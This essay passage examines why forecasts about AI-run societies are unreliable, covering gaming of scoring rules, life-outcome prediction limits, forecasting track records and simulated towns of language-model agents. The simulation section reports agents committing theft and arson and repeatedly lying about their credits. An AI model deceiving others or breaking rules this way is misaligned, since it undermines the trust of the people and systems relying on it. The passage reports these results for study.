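A forecast about a scoring system has to include how people will respond to the score. Colombia used a points formula to decide which households were poor enough for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that after local officials got hold of the formula and learned what to enter, the number of households scoring just inside the limit jumped.

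Such reactions can leave a rule falling mostly on people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a tax office's software flags cash deposits above $10,000, and it catches 100 fraudsters and 100 honest market traders. Half of the flags are correct. Then 90 of the fraudsters learn about the rule and start splitting their deposits. The software hasn't changed, but it now flags 10 fraudsters and 100 traders, so only 9% of the flags are correct. The honest traders are still flagged because they had no reason to study the rule.

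Rules also change who counts as different. The religious community of 400 households attracted little notice while everyone used paper, and became a problem for the state only when digital identity became normal. Even the size of a minority can depend on how people treat it. Only a few per cent of Americans born around 1900 wrote with their left hand, compared with about 12% of those born half a century later, probably because schools had stopped forcing left-handed children to switch. A count of left-handers in 1920 would have badly underestimated how many people right-handed tools inconvenienced.

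Economists can model some of these reactions, and an agency can test a rule in a few towns first. But a trial of a year or two won't show how people behave once they have grown up with a system.

### Predicting one life

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how well anyone can predict what will happen to a particular person. It used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000, with nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine. Research teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

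A total of 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using advanced machine learning. The researchers scored them on a scale where 0 means doing no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means getting everyone right. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, so a different technique wouldn't have corrected many of the errors.

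Later work has been only partly more successful. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues described a model called life2vec, trained on the health and work records of millions of Danes. It predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and was correct about 78% of the time in a group where half had died. Death is much rarer than that at those ages. If 2% of people died and the model correctly classified 78% of those who died and 78% of those who survived, only about 7% of its predictions of death would be correct.

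In a study published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues returned to 40 of the American families to interview them. They concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms, because important things go unmeasured and people with the same recorded facts can lead different lives. More data will probably help with predicting health, which leaves many traces in the records, but less with predicting evictions, which can depend on a landlord's mood or whether a cousin has a spare room.

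This limits any forecast about the caravan family, but it supports a prediction about groups. If an AI-run society makes harsh decisions based on what people are likely to do in ten years, it will misjudge a great many of them, though nobody can say beforehand which ones.

### Towns run by language models

Some researchers build small AI-run societies rather than wait for a real one. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents chose a name from a list, and both gained points if they chose the same one. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds, but each group still settled on one name. Groups settled on some names far more often than chance would suggest, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore not have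 revealed the group's bias.

The researchers then added agents that always used a name other than the established one. A large enough minority of these agents could overturn the convention. The size needed ranged from a few per cent of the group to about two-thirds, depending heavily on the model and the names. In a comparable experiment with people in 2018, the tipping point was about a quarter. These results are some evidence of how stubborn minorities can spread a harmless convention, but little evidence of whether a pension office would change a rule because of such a minority.

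*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten AI agents each for 15 days. The agents could work, trade, steal, commit arson and vote on new laws, and they died if they ran out of energy. The towns all had the same rules, which banned theft and violence, and differed only in the language model behind the agents.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crime | Self-government |
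|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate, with real dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None | Very high | Little |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Low | No votes cast |
| All four mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose, then levelled off | Busy but close to deadlock |

Agents in the Grok town committed about 180 crimes and died out within four days, according to Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Whether Claude was the safest depends on what one counts. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies, with 18 cases in which an agent told others it had no credits left while its account showed some. And if 98% of a town's votes are in favour, we can't tell how its government would treat dissenters, because there were hardly any.

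The models also behaved differently when they lived with other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, while Claude agents committed no offences in their own town but a few in the mixed one. Only three Grok and two Claude agents lived in the mixed town, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a government that used several models couldn't predict how they would act together by testing each one alone.

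Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs gave broadly similar results, but they report only one run per town. They also used the companies' cheaper models. The bigger weakness here is that the towns contained no people. No agent had a rare disease or a forbidden religion, and none depended on an office that didn't understand it. Researchers could add such characters, and more runs would show how stable the differences are. But companies replace their models so often that the results may describe models nobody uses by the time a government chooses a system. Still, the towns' results are a good reason to distrust any forecast about "AI rule" that doesn't name the system.

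### The record of political forecasts

Whether a state allows appeals or bans an opinion is a political question, and people have a poor record of predicting politics decades ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about twenty years. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

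Tetlock and his colleagues later identified people who forecast much better than that, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. He and three co-authors also examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Border changes matter here because they can suddenly turn a majority into a minority.

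The treatment of minorities has both improved and worsened in ways that surprised people. In 1996 Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and by 2021 the figure was 70%. Sarajevo hosted the 1984 Winter Olympics as a showcase of an ethnically mixed city, and eight years later it was under siege.

AI progress is also hard to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters with strong records how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They gave it a 2.3% chance on average, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Anyone forecasting an AI-run society in 2050 has to get both the politics and the technology right. Research on forecasting methods may help, but testing a method on 25-year forecasts takes 25 years.

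### What can be predicted

Some predictions avoid most of these obstacles because they are only about what will follow if officials set a system up in a certain way.

| If a system… | and… | then these people lose |
|---|---|---|
| spreads a year's income evenly over the year | nobody checks the payslips | Seasonal workers |
| minimises average error | the files don't show who needs more | The smaller group |
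| requires a fixed address | no official can waive it | The caravan family |
| refuses people who resemble past fraudsters | nobody re-examines refusals | Honest people who look like them |

Predictions like these don't require a theory of politics or a guess about which model will be popular in ten years. Anyone could have made the prediction about seasonal workers before Robodebt began, by doing simple arithmetic for one hypothetical fruit picker.

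These predictions are also easy to disprove if they are wrong. An agency that believes its address rule harms nobody can submit 50 applications from made-up families without an address and count how many get through. Predictions can also be favourable. For example, the sailor's chances should improve if an AI agent reads every letter and an official has the time and authority to depart from the rule.

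Conditional predictions can still fail when something outside the system intervenes. A charity might let the caravan family use its address, or a newspaper might embarrass the ministry into paying. The condition can also be harder to verify than it looks. A right of appeal may exist in law while the appeals body rejects nearly everyone, as South Africa's reportedly does. A prediction based on a working appeal would then be too optimistic.

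How likely each condition is remains a political question, with all the uncertainty that brings.
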